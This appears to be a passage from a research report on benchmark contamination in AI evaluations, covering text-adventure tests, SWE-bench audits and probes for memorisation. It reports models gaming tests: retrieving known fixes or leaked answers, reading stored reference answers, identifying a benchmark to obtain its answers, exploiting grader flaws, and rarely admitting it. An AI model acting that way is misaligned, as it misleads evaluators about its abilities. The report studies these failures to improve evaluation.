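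An action that solves a puzzle would be a better example. In *zork-bench*, a test harness for Zork, Aiken (2026) describes models that type "echo" immediately after entering the Loud Room. This is the correct solution, but nothing in their earlier play pointed to it. In the terms of the previous section, they use a hidden fact before discovering it. The strength of the evidence again depends on the guess rate, and commands about sound are a natural guess in a puzzle about noise. If one newcomer in 50 would try "echo" first and an exposed model would do so 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.02 = 45. That raises a 10% prior probability of exposure to 83%. Aiken does not name the models or count how often they did this, so the example can't be used to compare them.

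For Zork I, the prior should be much higher than 10%, because the game is famous and its solutions have been on the web for decades. Together with how the newest models play, this leaves little doubt that they were exposed to the game.

### Knowing a solution and carrying it out

A walkthrough alone does not seem to be enough to win, since older models did not do well. In 2023, ChatGPT could already identify collecting treasure as the goal of Zork and could vaguely recall the rooms and objects. In the main test by Tsai and colleagues, it earned only 10 points even though it chose from a list of valid commands at every step. Reminding it of its previous actions raised its score to 15.

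ChatGPT also had trouble reversing moves it had been shown. The same researchers gave it 70 steps of a correct walkthrough and asked where various moves would lead. It answered correctly 75% of the time for single moves in the walkthrough, 29% for the same paths in reverse, and 10% for two reversed moves in a row. A player with this weakness can follow a route, but after a wrong turn it often can't work out how to get back, even though it has the information it needs.

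*Playing With AI*, the February 2026 study of Zork I, found similar problems in much newer chatbots. It ran each combination of model and prompt five times, for up to 500 moves. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored only about 75 of the 350 points, and a detailed prompt based on the game's manual did not help. ChatGPT returned several times to a mailbox it had already emptied. Claude wrote that the maze "has a specific solution" but then planned to drop objects as markers or try directions systematically. In one run it used its lantern as a marker and later entered a dark area without a light.

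The low scores do not establish the study's conclusion that there was little or no contamination, because a model may have read a solution without being able to recall it or carry it out. Claude's remark about the maze is similarly ambiguous. Claude may have known that a solution existed without knowing what it was, or it may only have said something true of every maze. The chatbots of February 2026 had much the same walkthroughs available to them as the models that scored 85.7% and 100% later that year.

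Cui and colleagues think Astra improves on earlier models more because it can recover from disruptions than because it knows more. In their account, earlier models also start a remembered sequence, but they fall into unproductive loops after a death, a reset or an unexpected event. Astra gets back on track and follows the sequence to its end.

The loops are easy to find in the older runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 40 points in Zork I by step 71, then spent its last 30 or so steps walking through rooms it knew and repeating actions that had not worked. The step limit was not the main obstacle. When the researchers gave OpenAI's o3 1,000 steps, its score rose from 13.3% to only 20.9%, still below the walkthrough's score after 100 steps.

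The evidence that recovery is the decisive difference is less solid. It comes mostly from reading transcripts, and the researchers did not measure how much of each game the different models remembered. Automatic counts of certain mistakes differ only a little between models. In the first 100 steps of a Jericho game, Astra made an average of 7.1 of these mistakes and Claude Opus 5.5 made 8.2, while the ten best earlier models made 7.7 to 11.6. The two newest models also ran at maximum reasoning effort, unlike the earlier ones. TALES can replay a recorded run and hand control to a model at the last step. Researchers could therefore test recovery much more directly by placing several models in the same game just after the same death and comparing how they continue.

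A small experiment comes closer to isolating the ability to recover from mistakes, because every player was given the solution. *Can language models save us from the drudgery of playing video games?*, an Affine Layer blog post last updated in April 2026, describes runs of Zork I with the game's manual and a full guide in the prompt, plus a map for models that could read images. Most models did badly once something went wrong. Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the guide closely, but it had picked up a leaflet at the start, which left it carrying too much to climb a chimney, and it never recovered. In a separate attempt, with an added instruction to drop the leaflet, it scored 98 points. OpenAI's o3-pro recovered from most of its mistakes and scored 222 points in 348 actions. A person with the same materials scored all 350 points in 360 actions. Each model's listed score comes from a single run, so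 the exact ranking means little, but the runs show that a model can score far below the maximum even when it has been given the solution.

GPT-4o's failure to act on what it knew in *FlashAdventure* is consistent with the same pattern. People playing those games took an average of 251 steps between finding a piece of information and acting on it, which leaves plenty of time for a model to lose track of a plan.

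### Whether a memory is worth more to a stronger model

If weaker models can't use what they remember, the same exposure may inflate a stronger model's score more. Suppose two models remember the same solution, but each must recover from five setbacks to win with it. A model that recovers from each setback half the time wins 0.5⁵, or about 3%, of its games. A model that recovers 90% of the time wins 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If neither could win without the memory, exposure raises the weaker model's win rate by about 3 percentage points and the stronger model's by about 59.

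Phan and colleagues provide a partial test. They ran models on their 25 games for 500 steps, once without help and once with Infocom's official hint booklets in the prompt. The booklets give increasingly explicit hints for each puzzle, which the player still has to interpret and apply, unlike a walkthrough. The scores are the average percentage of each game's checkpoints that a model reached, so they are not comparable with the TALES scores.

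| Model | Without hints | With hints | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 12.3 | 13.4 | 1.1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12.0 | 18.1 | 6.1 |
| Grok 3 mini | 22.4 | 32.2 | 9.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 22.8 | 37.5 | 14.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2 | 60.6 | 37.4 |
| GPT-5 | 37.8 | 70.0 | 32.2 |

The same booklets raised Claude 3.5 Haiku's score by about 1 point and GPT-5's by more than 30. Grok 3 mini, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro played about equally well without hints but gained very different amounts from them. The ability to use a solution seems partly separate from the ability to find one, and a score without hints does not show how well a model can use a solution.

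This supports the idea that the same information can help a stronger model more. It doesn't show how large the effect is for contamination, because a memory from training, unlike a booklet in the prompt, can be incomplete or wrong. The experiment also shows that these models did not already have the contents of the booklets in a usable form. If GPT-5 had been able to recall every solution, the hints would have added little to its score.

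Inflation also does not have to keep growing as models improve. Once a model can discover every hidden fact within the step limit, an exposed copy and an unexposed copy both score 100%, and inflation is zero. Models may already have reached this point on the synthetic games in TALES. Inflation is probably largest at an intermediate stage, when a model can carry out a long solution but could not yet find it alone within the step limit. The best models may now be at that stage on many of the Jericho games.

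### Skill as a rival explanation

Astra also plays well in games whose solutions it is unlikely to have read. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 99.9% on the benchmark's semi-private puzzle games, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model beat the human baseline for efficient play on 96% of levels. OpenAI may have trained it on similar puzzles, but that would have given it practice at this kind of game rather than memory of these ones. Its skill at unfamiliar games may also explain why it needs few steps in a text adventure.

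Cui and colleagues give an example of real discovery from Break-In, a less well-known text adventure outside their suite. Astra had to get past a cockerel guarding a chicken coop. At step 177, its reasoning connected a red hat with the red comb on a rooster's head. It put the hat on at step 217, and at step 231 the cockerel looked closely at Astra's head and let it in. A model that remembered the solution would have had no reason to work out the connection or wait so long to use it. The trajectory shows where the idea came from, unlike one in which a model types "echo" on entering the Loud Room.

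Other models can also solve new adventures. In *Claude Opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the developer of a game made to test language models describes how quickly models went from failing the game to solving it.

Newer models may not have become much better at learning during play. Epoch AI, a research group, tested models on the card game Earthborne Rangers and found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 outscored GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. However, the newer models were better from the start, and the group saw no evidence that they learned faster. Their advantage came from training, and could be better general judgement, knowledge of this game or both.

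The harness can also change a score while the model's exposure stays the same. Astra scored 99.9% in a harness that preserves its reasoning between requests. In ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets the model carry forward only its own notes, it scored 62.7%, even at a higher reasoning setting. Cui and colleagues checked 1,100 responses in which Claude Opus 4.8 played TALES by typing its commands as plain text. In 478 of them, it invented the game's replies and its own next moves after its command, then treated them as real. On matched runs, its average score was 38.9% when it submitted commands through a special tool and 5.3% when it did not. An auditor who compared a model in a good harness with one in a bad harness could easily mistake the difference for inflation.

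### Why TALES does not count wasted steps

A count of unnecessary moves would be very useful for detecting contamination, since a model that knows the solution should make fewer of them. Cui and colleagues can automatically detect two other kinds of failure by replaying each run alongside the game's full internal state. In the first, the model ignores feedback, for instance by repeating a command that has failed. In the second, it loses track of its situation. Both are mistakes whether or not the model already knew the solution.

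Wasted steps are harder to label because the label depends on what the model already knew. Opening the mailbox at the start of Zork I is sensible for a newcomer but wasted for a player who remembers that it contains only a leaflet of little use, and the recorded action is the same in both cases.

The problem remains when people label mistakes by hand, as the researchers also did for 28 runs by Claude models. In one run, the task was to freeze some lead, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet opened a kitchen freezer. The researchers counted this as a reasoning failure because a freezer is an unlikely place to find lead. But a player who has to freeze something might reasonably want to look at the freezer, and the recorded action is consistent with either purpose.

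The failures that TALES does count are no substitute. They track overall performance closely, and the best models make very few of them, but a low count could reflect either skill or prior exposure. A skilled newcomer makes few because it pays attention to the game's replies, while an exposed model may make few because it already knows which commands work.

### The size of the inflation

Cui and colleagues conclude that part of the newest models' Jericho score comes from carrying out remembered plans. They do not say how large that part is, and it can't be determined from their recordings, which include Astra's actual score, 66.9%, but not the score of an unexposed copy. Every trajectory in the collection is consistent with an unexposed score of 60%, which would put inflation at about 7 points, and with one of 20%, which would put it at about 47.

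Even if a model writes in its reasoning that it remembers a game, this does not show how much memory raised its score in that game. Astra may have memorized the walkthrough for Zork I and still been able to solve some of the puzzles without it. Memory can also lower a score, for example when a model follows a remembered route that no longer fits the state of the game. An auditor can mark the actions that depended on undiscovered facts and add up the points that followed, but this total does not measure the inflation, because an unexposed model might have earned some of those points later in the run with its remaining steps.

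The direct evidence also covers only one game. Astra's remark about the walkthrough concerns Zork I, which contributes only about 1.6 points (85.7 ÷ 54) to Astra's average of 66.9 across 54 games. To argue that contamination inflated the average by much more than that, an auditor needs evidence from the other games. Higher scores on famous games than on obscure ones would not be enough, because the games also differ in difficulty. The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy is among the best-known text adventures, and Astra earned less than 40% of its points.

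Cui and colleagues recommend testing models on newly written games. These would have to be replaced regularly, because a game can enter the next round of training once someone publishes a transcript. TALES adds to this problem because the researchers release the models' actions and scores even for games whose text they withhold under restrictive licences, and the actions from a winning run form a walkthrough.

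## Other ways a model can get inside information during a test

In the TALES runs, a model received little besides a short prompt and the game's replies, so it had few possible sources for a solution other than its training. Many tests supply much more, such as long instructions, a web search tool or a folder of files, any of which may contain the answer. A model that finds the answer there can skip exploration, just like one that learned the walkthrough in training, and earn the same score.

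### Tracing a fact to its source

To tell these cases apart, an auditor can take each decisive hidden fact (one without which the run would have scored lower) and look for where the model got it:

1. Find the first action that depends on the fact.
2. Search everything the model received before that action, including the prompt, the environment's replies, search results and any files it opened.
3. Note the earliest place where the fact appears, or "nowhere" if it doesn't.
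4. For a "nowhere", estimate how likely an uninformed player would be to guess the fact.

A model's use of a fact suggests that it learned the fact in training only if the fact appears nowhere earlier in the run and a lucky or well-informed guess is unlikely. If the fact appears earlier, the run provides little evidence about training either way, because the model may have known the fact before reading it.

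Suppose a model with a web search tool plays an invented mystery game. The prompt mentions that portraits in the game react to speech. The game begins in a hall with a clock stopped at 3:40. The model searches the web for the commands the game accepts, and one of the results also mentions that the study key is in the piano. The model takes the key, enters the study and opens a three-digit lock with 340. Then it says "larkspur" to a portrait, which swings aside to reveal a missing will.

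| Fact the model used | Where it first appears | Does it point to training? |
|---|---|---|
| Portraits react to speech | Prompt | No |
| The study key is in the piano | Search result | No |
| The lock opens at 340 | Observation (the stopped clock) | No |
| The password is "larkspur" | Nowhere | Yes, unless it was a guess |

An auditor who searched the record only for "340" would miss the clock and wrongly attribute the model's deduction to training. The password also has to be checked against indirect clues. If the hall had contained a vase of blue flowers, for example, a good player might have tried the names of a few. But if nothing in the game suggests flowers, a newcomer would almost never guess the word, so the model's use of it is strong evidence of exposure. It is also the only such evidence in the run, even though the model explored very little throughout.

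CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the logs of its Cybench runs for guesses. Cybench is a set of 40 hacking challenges in which the solver must find a secret string. All 14 models guessed the string on at least one challenge, and none of the guesses was right. If a model submitted a correct string that appeared nowhere earlier in the log, a lucky guess would be a very unlikely explanation.

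Large tests produce too many trajectories for people to read. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a system in which AI reviewers check each trajectory against a list of known problems with that benchmark. If the reviewer misses a leak, the case looks like a "nowhere". Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, compared an AI reviewer with human labels on one set of medical questions. The reviewer caught 83.3% of the cases in which a web page had revealed the answer. An auditor who relied on it would have counted the other sixth as possible evidence of training, so a person should check any "nowhere" that matters to the conclusion.

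The model's own account can't replace this search. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, models rarely admitted to cheating or mentioned it in their reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The search also needs a complete record. Wang and colleagues could get only the final answers, summaries and lists of visited pages from commercial research agents. If a fact is missing from such a record, the model may still have read it in a step the company doesn't show.

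### Hints in the prompt

The people who run a test sometimes put inside information in the prompt. Cui and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on the ten cooking games in TALES, comparing their own bare prompt with versions that included the kinds of help found in the prompts of four other projects (BALROG, IGE, AgentBoard and verl-agent).

| Prompt | Help it includes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| TALES | None | 18% |
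| BALROG | Forms of command, rules of the game world | 28% |
| IGE | Forms of command, rules of the game world | 28% |
| AgentBoard | Forms of command | 32% |
| verl-agent | Every valid action at each step | 39% |

Training can't explain these differences, because the model and the games were the same throughout. Giving the model the rules of the game world as well as the command formats did not raise the score further, though a four-point difference over ten games may be noise.

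A player could learn what forms commands take by typing "help", but couldn't get a list of every valid action from within the game. Cui and colleagues call such a list privileged information. A model that picks from the list doesn't need the failed attempts by which a newcomer learns what the game accepts, so its trajectory looks different. It might also pick an unusual command, such as "echo" in Zork's Loud Room, because it was one of the options. When other projects supplied this sort of information during reinforcement learning, it could inflate success rates by up to 60%.

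In software repair, the task description can reveal the fix. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used repair benchmark, and classed 22 as leaking details of the solution or the tests. One description specified which block of code to update, around which call and in which function. A model that went straight to that block would appear to remember the gold patch when it was only following instructions. Engineers rewrote the description to state how the program should behave, so that the model had to find the code to change.

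Suspicions of this kind are often wrong. Engineers rejected the automated reviewers' complaints about 45 tasks, and 26 of those complaints alleged a leaked solution. A task may need a detailed description to be fair, so an auditor should check whether the description contains the fact that the model used.

### Answers found by live search

A model that can search the web may find the test itself. In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI ran three of Perplexity's search agents on three sets of questions and checked whether the agents retrieved a copy of the test from Hugging Face, a site for sharing data sets. They did so on about 3% of the questions. The rate was around 1% on SimpleQA (short factual questions), 3.4% on Humanity's Last Exam (expert-written questions) and up to 4.2% on GPQA (science questions).

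The affected questions might be easier than the others, so a higher score on them would not prove that the copies helped. The researchers therefore ran the same questions again with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%. Even if this means 15 percentage points, it would change the score on the whole test by only about half a point. On GPQA, the agents did no better on the affected questions than on the others, but the second run still revealed an effect on one agent, Sonar Deep Research, whose accuracy fell when the site was blocked.

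The true number of leaks is probably higher, because the check covered only one site and recognised copies only by their web addresses. When the researchers limited searches to pages older than the test, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA also fell. Newer pages had evidently raised the scores, though some of those pages may not have contained answers from the test.

Retrieving a page about a test can affect a model's accuracy very differently from retrieving the answers. Wang and colleagues distinguished links that mention a benchmark, pages that contain the question, and pages that contain both the question and its answer. They recorded the current answer of an open research agent, Tongyi Deep Research, just before and just after each kind of leak. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, accuracy rose from 8% to 90% when the agent retrieved a page with the answer. It fell from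 48% to 31% when the agent only received a link related to the benchmark. These figures are noisy because the researchers counted a step with no answer as wrong, but they don't support assuming that every such link raises accuracy.

Finding a page with the answer may raise a model's score only slightly. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so these pages probably added no more than about two points. The 97% could still include questions that the model learned in training, and turning off search does not detect those.

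Anthropic dealt with the same problem on BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online. The benchmark measures the ability to search, so testers can't disable search. According to a March 2026 correction to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, an improved check flagged 11 problems that a team of several copies of the model had solved in an unintended way. *Eval Awareness in Web-Enabled Benchmarks* reports that nine involved answers that had leaked onto the public web, and that in the other two the model identified the test and obtained its answers.

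Anthropic removed the leaks and ran the 11 problems again. Claude Opus 4.6 still solved eight of them, so its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 as wrong would have lowered the score to about 85.9%, which would have been too harsh, since the model evidently could solve most of these problems without the leaks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also had 11 flagged problems, but Anthropic reports that it solved only five on the second attempt. Its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%, more than twice the drop for Opus.

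### Solutions left in the test environment

A model can also find the answer in the test environment itself, without using the internet. In software repair, for example, a carelessly prepared copy of the project may still include the developers' later fix. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models used such leftovers on two repair benchmarks and during training. Leftovers in training are particularly harmful because reinforcement learning rewards the model for looking for them. On *SlackBench* (2026), a benchmark about collaborative software projects, agents could access the stored reference answers and used them in a few runs.

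In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, an overview of CAISI's findings, Hamin and Edelman report that models from 2025 and earlier succeeded by finding solution information in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench and at least 0.1% of runs on the code-repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

A newer model retrieved known fixes far more often. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, audited 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. In 63% of the successful runs, the model had retrieved the known fix rather than worked it out. It usually found the fix on the public web, and less often in the copy of the project it had been given. When Cursor removed the project's history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

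Such leaks can also exaggerate the progress from one model to the next. Under the same restrictions, the older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a similar benchmark with more programming languages, the restrictions cut Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.6 from 14.8 points to 6.0.

Still, the 63% greatly overstates how much the model depended on the known fixes. When its score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, the model lost only 16% of its successes. If the restrictions affected only the runs with retrieved fixes, the model solved about three quarters of those tasks again without them. Dan and colleagues found something similar with another leading model, which had copied published solutions on 351 of the tasks it solved. With the source blocked, it still solved 237 of them.

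*UserSWE* (2026), another benchmark for coding agents, makes this distinction in its review of trajectories. Reviewers flag a leak whether it comes from the hidden tests, the wording of the prompt or the project's history, but they call the score untrustworthy only if the flagged behaviour changed the final verdict.

Access to the grading code can cause two problems. The code may reveal the exact output the tests expect, which the auditor can trace like any other fact. The model may also exploit a flaw in the grading to earn points without doing the task, which Hamin and Edelman call grader gaming. In their logs, they found this in at least 4.8% of runs on CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Such a run can also have a high score despite little exploration, but the auditor won't find a source for the missing knowledge because the model never needed it.

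### Why each cause needs its own remedy

Suppose three models each score 80% on a benchmark and would each score 60% without inside information. The first had hints in its prompt, the second found answers online, and the third learned answers in training. Removing the hints from the prompt would lower only the first model's score to 60%.

Testers can remove hints or give them to every model without changing the tasks. For live search, they can block the pages that contain answers and rerun the affected questions. No list of blocked sites is complete, so Han and colleagues recommend combining several filters with a review of what the model retrieved. Turning search off is safer, but it makes no sense for a benchmark like BrowseComp, which tests web browsing.

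Testers need to remove leaks from the test environment. In the revised SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues removed the later fixes from each project's history and allowed network access only to the service that runs the model. They also graded each solution in a fresh copy of the project, so that changes the model made elsewhere in its workspace couldn't affect the result. *Shortcutting the Fix* (2026), a study of three open models, reports that telling a model to write its own solution greatly reduced shortcuts with little effect on problem-solving, but warns that this instruction can't replace isolation.

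None of these measures removes what a model learned in training, so testers also need held-out tasks. But new tasks don't protect against the other causes. CAISI points out that a model can find a solution during a test even if the benchmark is newer than the model. If a team mistakes a leak in its environment for contamination from training, it could write new tasks, run them in the same environment and get the same inflated score.

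Even in a closed environment, a model can remember solutions from its training. The model that had copied published solutions solved 237 of those tasks again with the source blocked. It may have worked out the fixes or remembered them, and the score is the same in both cases.

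## Evidence from questioning the model

One way to investigate whether a model memorized a solution or worked it out is to ask it about the task. An elicitation probe is a question or prompt meant to draw out evidence that the model has memorized test material. It requires no access to weights or token probabilities, so anyone who can use the public service can try one.

### Completing a passage or picking the original

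The simplest probe is to give the model the beginning of a test item and ask for the rest. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026), for example, gave open models the first 60% of each question and measured how closely their continuations matched the withheld 40%. If a model reproduces a long and unpredictable passage, prior exposure to the item is almost the only explanation.

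A model's failure to reproduce a benchmark item is very weak evidence that it wasn't trained on that item. Golchin and Surdeanu (2025), in *Data Contamination Quiz*, trained GPT-3.5 on 1,000 items from MeetingBank, a set of meeting summaries, then asked it to complete 100 of them. The model reproduced only one, even counting near matches. They also found that a November 2023 version of GPT-4 often declined to complete items, whereas the June version had complied.

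An alternative is a multiple-choice quiz. Each question offers the original item, three versions in which GPT-4 has replaced some words with synonyms, and "none of these". The model has to identify the original with a single letter, which also avoids triggering filters against reproducing copyrighted text.

Models tend to prefer certain letters, so the researchers first run the quiz without the originals, using four altered versions. On 100 items from AG News, a set of news articles, GPT-4 chose A 29 times, "none of these" 71 times, and never B, C or D. The researchers then put the originals in each of the neglected positions in turn. GPT-4 picked them 88 times in position B, 80 times in C and 75 times in D. The highest of these figures is the upper estimate of contamination. The lower estimate corrects it for chance:

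κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is how often the model picks the original in that position, and pₑ is how often it picks the same letter when the original is absent. For GPT-4 on AG News, pₑ was zero, so κ equals pₒ. For GPT-3.5 on a set of film reviews, pₒ was 55% and pₑ was 16%, so κ is (0.55 − 0.16) ÷ (1 − 0.16), or about 46%.

The researchers tested both probes on the GPT-3.5 model that they had trained on MeetingBank:

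| Share of the 100 items that the model had trained on | Quiz estimate | Items completed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86–87% | 1% |
| 50% | 46–49% | 0% |
| 0% | 0–3% | 0% |

Suppose an auditor thinks a model is equally likely to have trained on a particular item or not. In the quiz, a model picks the original 87% of the time if it trained on the item and 3% of the time if it didn't. At these rates, picking the original raises the probability of exposure from 50% to about 97%, and missing it lowers the probability to about 12%. Failing to complete the item lowers it only to 49.7%. These figures are probably too favourable to the quiz, because the tested model had trained on the items very recently. An item that appeared once among trillions of words of training data may leave a much fainter trace.

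The correction also accounts only for preferences for letters, so a model might still pick the original because it is the only version that reads as if a person wrote it. The 0% row is evidence against this for GPT-3.5, as is a similar test for Llama 2. The researchers did not run that test on GPT-4, which scored at least 80% on four of the seven data sets they examined.

A more basic limitation for interactive tasks is that the quiz detects only exposure to exact wording. It could show that a model was trained on the room descriptions of a text adventure. But a walkthrough may exist in dozens of versions by different players, and a model that learned the route from one might not recognise the wording of another.

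Masking single words is a compromise between completion and multiple choice. Ravichander and colleagues hide words that are hard to predict from the rest of the passage and ask the model to fill them in. To check the method, they trained GPT-3.5 on GPQA, a set of science questions. The model filled in 17% of the hidden words correctly before training and 90% afterwards. When they dropped the words that another model could guess, these figures fell to 7% and 85%. The choice of words matters a great deal. On another science test, one of the words GPT-4 restored was "photosynthesis", in a question about what the process produces, and a well-read student might also have guessed it.

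In a comparison of probes on passages from novels, each probe identified some memorised texts that the others missed. An auditor who finds no sign of memorisation with one probe should therefore try another before drawing strong conclusions.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

A model may also be able to recite the solution to a task. OpenAI looked for this in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from 12 public Python projects. In each task, the model receives a bug report and the project as it stood before the fix. It writes a code change, which counts as correct if it passes tests the model can't see.

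OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the suspicion arose. At least six engineers had reviewed each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and the company found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Some tests accepted only a particular function name that the description never mentioned, so a correct repair could fail. These faults make such tasks useful for detecting contamination, because a solver without inside information has almost no chance of passing.

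GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included this parameter and dated it to "around 4.1 or 4.2". Django did introduce it in version 4.1. This is an example of use before discovery in a software task. Outsiders could not read the model's reasoning as OpenAI could, but they could have looked for the unexplained parameter in the finished code.

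The source of the model's knowledge is less clear. OpenAI points to Django's public release notes, so the model may have known about later versions of Django without having seen the benchmark or the gold patch. That knowledge probably raised its score on this task, since the tests check for the parameter. If all 31 of GPT-5.2's successes depended on such knowledge, they would account for 6.2 percentage points of its score (31 ÷ 500). OpenAI shows the reasoning for only one of them, so the true figure could be much lower. It could also be higher, because memory may have helped on tasks with sound tests too.

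To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and the chat version of GPT-5.2 about every task. GPT-5 received each task's identifier, description, gold patch and tests. It then had 15 turns to draw out what the other model remembered, and could change its instructions, its questions or the opening words of the model's reply depending on what worked.

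After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new task-specific information had appeared and graded the contamination from "none" to "strong". A questioner that knows the answer can easily give it away, so a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much in the strong cases. People then reviewed the strong examples that OpenAI published.

The clearest example came from Gemini. The bug was that Django accepted usernames ending in a line break. The question gave only the task's identifier, django__django-11099, and asked for the description and the fix. Gemini gave the right file, the right line numbers and this change, which matches the gold patch:

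```
- regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
+ regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'
```

In Python's regular expressions, `$` also matches just before a final line break, while `\Z` matches only at the very end of the text. A programmer who knew about the bug might well write the same fix. But the identifier contains nothing about usernames or line breaks, so Gemini must have learned to connect the number with the bug in training, unless an earlier turn revealed the connection.

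The other two examples are weaker than OpenAI's description suggests. GPT-5.2 received an identifier and part of a bug report about Django querying the database when the username is `None` (missing). It proposed returning early `if username is None or password is None`. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, and the two added lines do match it, including the password check, which the hint did not mention. But GPT-5.2 put them too early in the function, before the code that looks for the username under another name, where they would lock out users of any site that logs people in by, say, email address.

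Claude Opus 4.5 quoted, word for word, a comment and four lines of code that the fix deletes from Astropy, an astronomy library. The question had already explained what the fix changed, so Claude could have answered from memory of the old source code alone, which the benchmark gives to every model.

### How common the recall is

OpenAI reports that every model it tested could reproduce a gold patch or specific details of the description for certain tasks. It does not report how many tasks, so the audit can't show which model remembers most or how much of the benchmark is affected. (OpenAI itself has stopped reporting scores on it, and Anthropic, according to *SWE Atlas* (2026), screens its own results for signs of memorisation.)

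A rate would also need careful interpretation, because 15 attempts per task give many chances for a false positive. If each turn independently had a 1% chance of producing a detail that the judge wrongly counted as recall, the chance of at least one false positive per task would be 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or about 14%. Over 500 tasks, that would be about 70 tasks wrongly flagged for each model.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) give rates for this benchmark in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, from a similar experiment with human judges. They split each bug report into pieces and revealed them to the model one round at a time, from the broadest to the most specific. The model could not open the project. After each round, the judges checked whether its answer contained correct details that it had not yet received.

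For every model tested, more than 65% of the tasks produced what the paper calls clear evidence of leakage, and in more than 18% the model recalled part of the patch or the tests. The second figure is more useful because the first also includes tasks where the model only named the right file or function, which someone who knows Django well can often do from a bug report. Asking the same questions about bugs newer than the models would show how much of the 65% comes from this kind of knowledge.

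### From recall to a solved task

In *Cross-Context Verification*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 attempt each of OpenAI's three example tasks in five separate sessions at temperature 0, with only the bug report to work from. On the two Django tasks, it wrote the same patch all five times, character for character, in under six seconds on average and without first analysing the problem. The patches were identical or nearly identical to the gold patches. Although Claude had not seen the project's files, the patches fitted them and passed the tests.

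On the Astropy task, Claude analysed the problem first, took about 17 seconds and wrote five different patches, none of them close to the gold patch. Song therefore calls the earlier suspicion about this task a false positive. In the terms used here, there was exposure but no sign of inflation, because Claude Opus 4.5 had certainly seen the old Astropy code but its successor showed no sign of using a remembered fix.

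Identical answers don't prove recall, though. Both Django fixes are tiny, and a good programmer might write the same two lines every time. The study covers only nine tasks, three of which fell into its contaminated group. The stronger evidence is that the patches fitted files Claude had not opened, which shows that it knew the project's code.

Short fixes also make it hard to show that exposure to a task inflated a model's score. They are easy to remember and to work out, so the tasks a model can recite may be ones it would have solved anyway. If it succeeds more often on those tasks than on others, part of the difference may be that they are easier.

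### Asking about games

An auditor can ask a model directly about a game's rules, places and solutions. *FlashAdventure* asked models ten questions about five games, and human graders compared the answers with a walkthrough. Only GPT-4o showed any sign of contamination.

GPT-4o gave no fully correct answers, and its three partly correct ones are weak evidence of exposure. One question was what a player should do on Main Street in a Sherlock Holmes game. The correct answer is to talk to a boy selling newspapers. GPT-4o mentioned a boy and a newspaper, but suggested getting the paper in other ways, such as buying it from a shop. A boy with newspapers is a stock figure in stories of that period, so GPT-4o could have guessed that much. Another question was what a player in a dating game gains by going to work, and the answer is mainly money.

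The researchers also asked both models for the combination of a padlock in an escape game, which is 6428. This was a much better test because the combination, like that of the safe, is almost impossible to guess. A correct answer would have been strong evidence of exposure, but neither model gave one. Ten questions like this would have revealed much more than the ten the researchers used, most of which have answers that a model could plausibly guess.

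Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, studied whether models accept secret and unfair advantages over other players. They interviewed twelve models about two games to find out whether the models' behaviour might come from prior knowledge of the games. They asked for specific rules and told the models not to make anything up.

The first game was Liar's Bar, a card game of bluffing. GPT-4.1 confidently described a different game, with 30 cards in five colours that stand for drinks. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 said they did not know Liar's Bar, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a very hesitant answer. GPT-4.1 made the same kind of error as ChatGPT did when it invented a walkthrough of Zork with a lantern in the mailbox, but GPT-4.1 had been explicitly told not to invent rules.

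The second game was Cleanup, a well-known research environment in which players collect apples and keep a river clean. The researchers had converted it to text and changed some details, but all four commercial models described the original. For example, a player in the researchers' version can "zap" another and freeze them for 5 steps, while Gemini and DeepSeek both answered 25. Although the researchers marked these answers as wrong, the answers are still evidence of exposure to the original game, because two models are unlikely to invent the same number. An auditor can test for such exposure by changing a few details of a public environment and checking whether a model gives the old values or the new ones.

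All eight open models answered that they did not know either game. Cleanup has appeared in research papers since 2018, so some of the models were probably trained on a description of it. Those models may have been unable to recall the description, or the instruction not to invent anything may have made them more likely to deny knowing the game.

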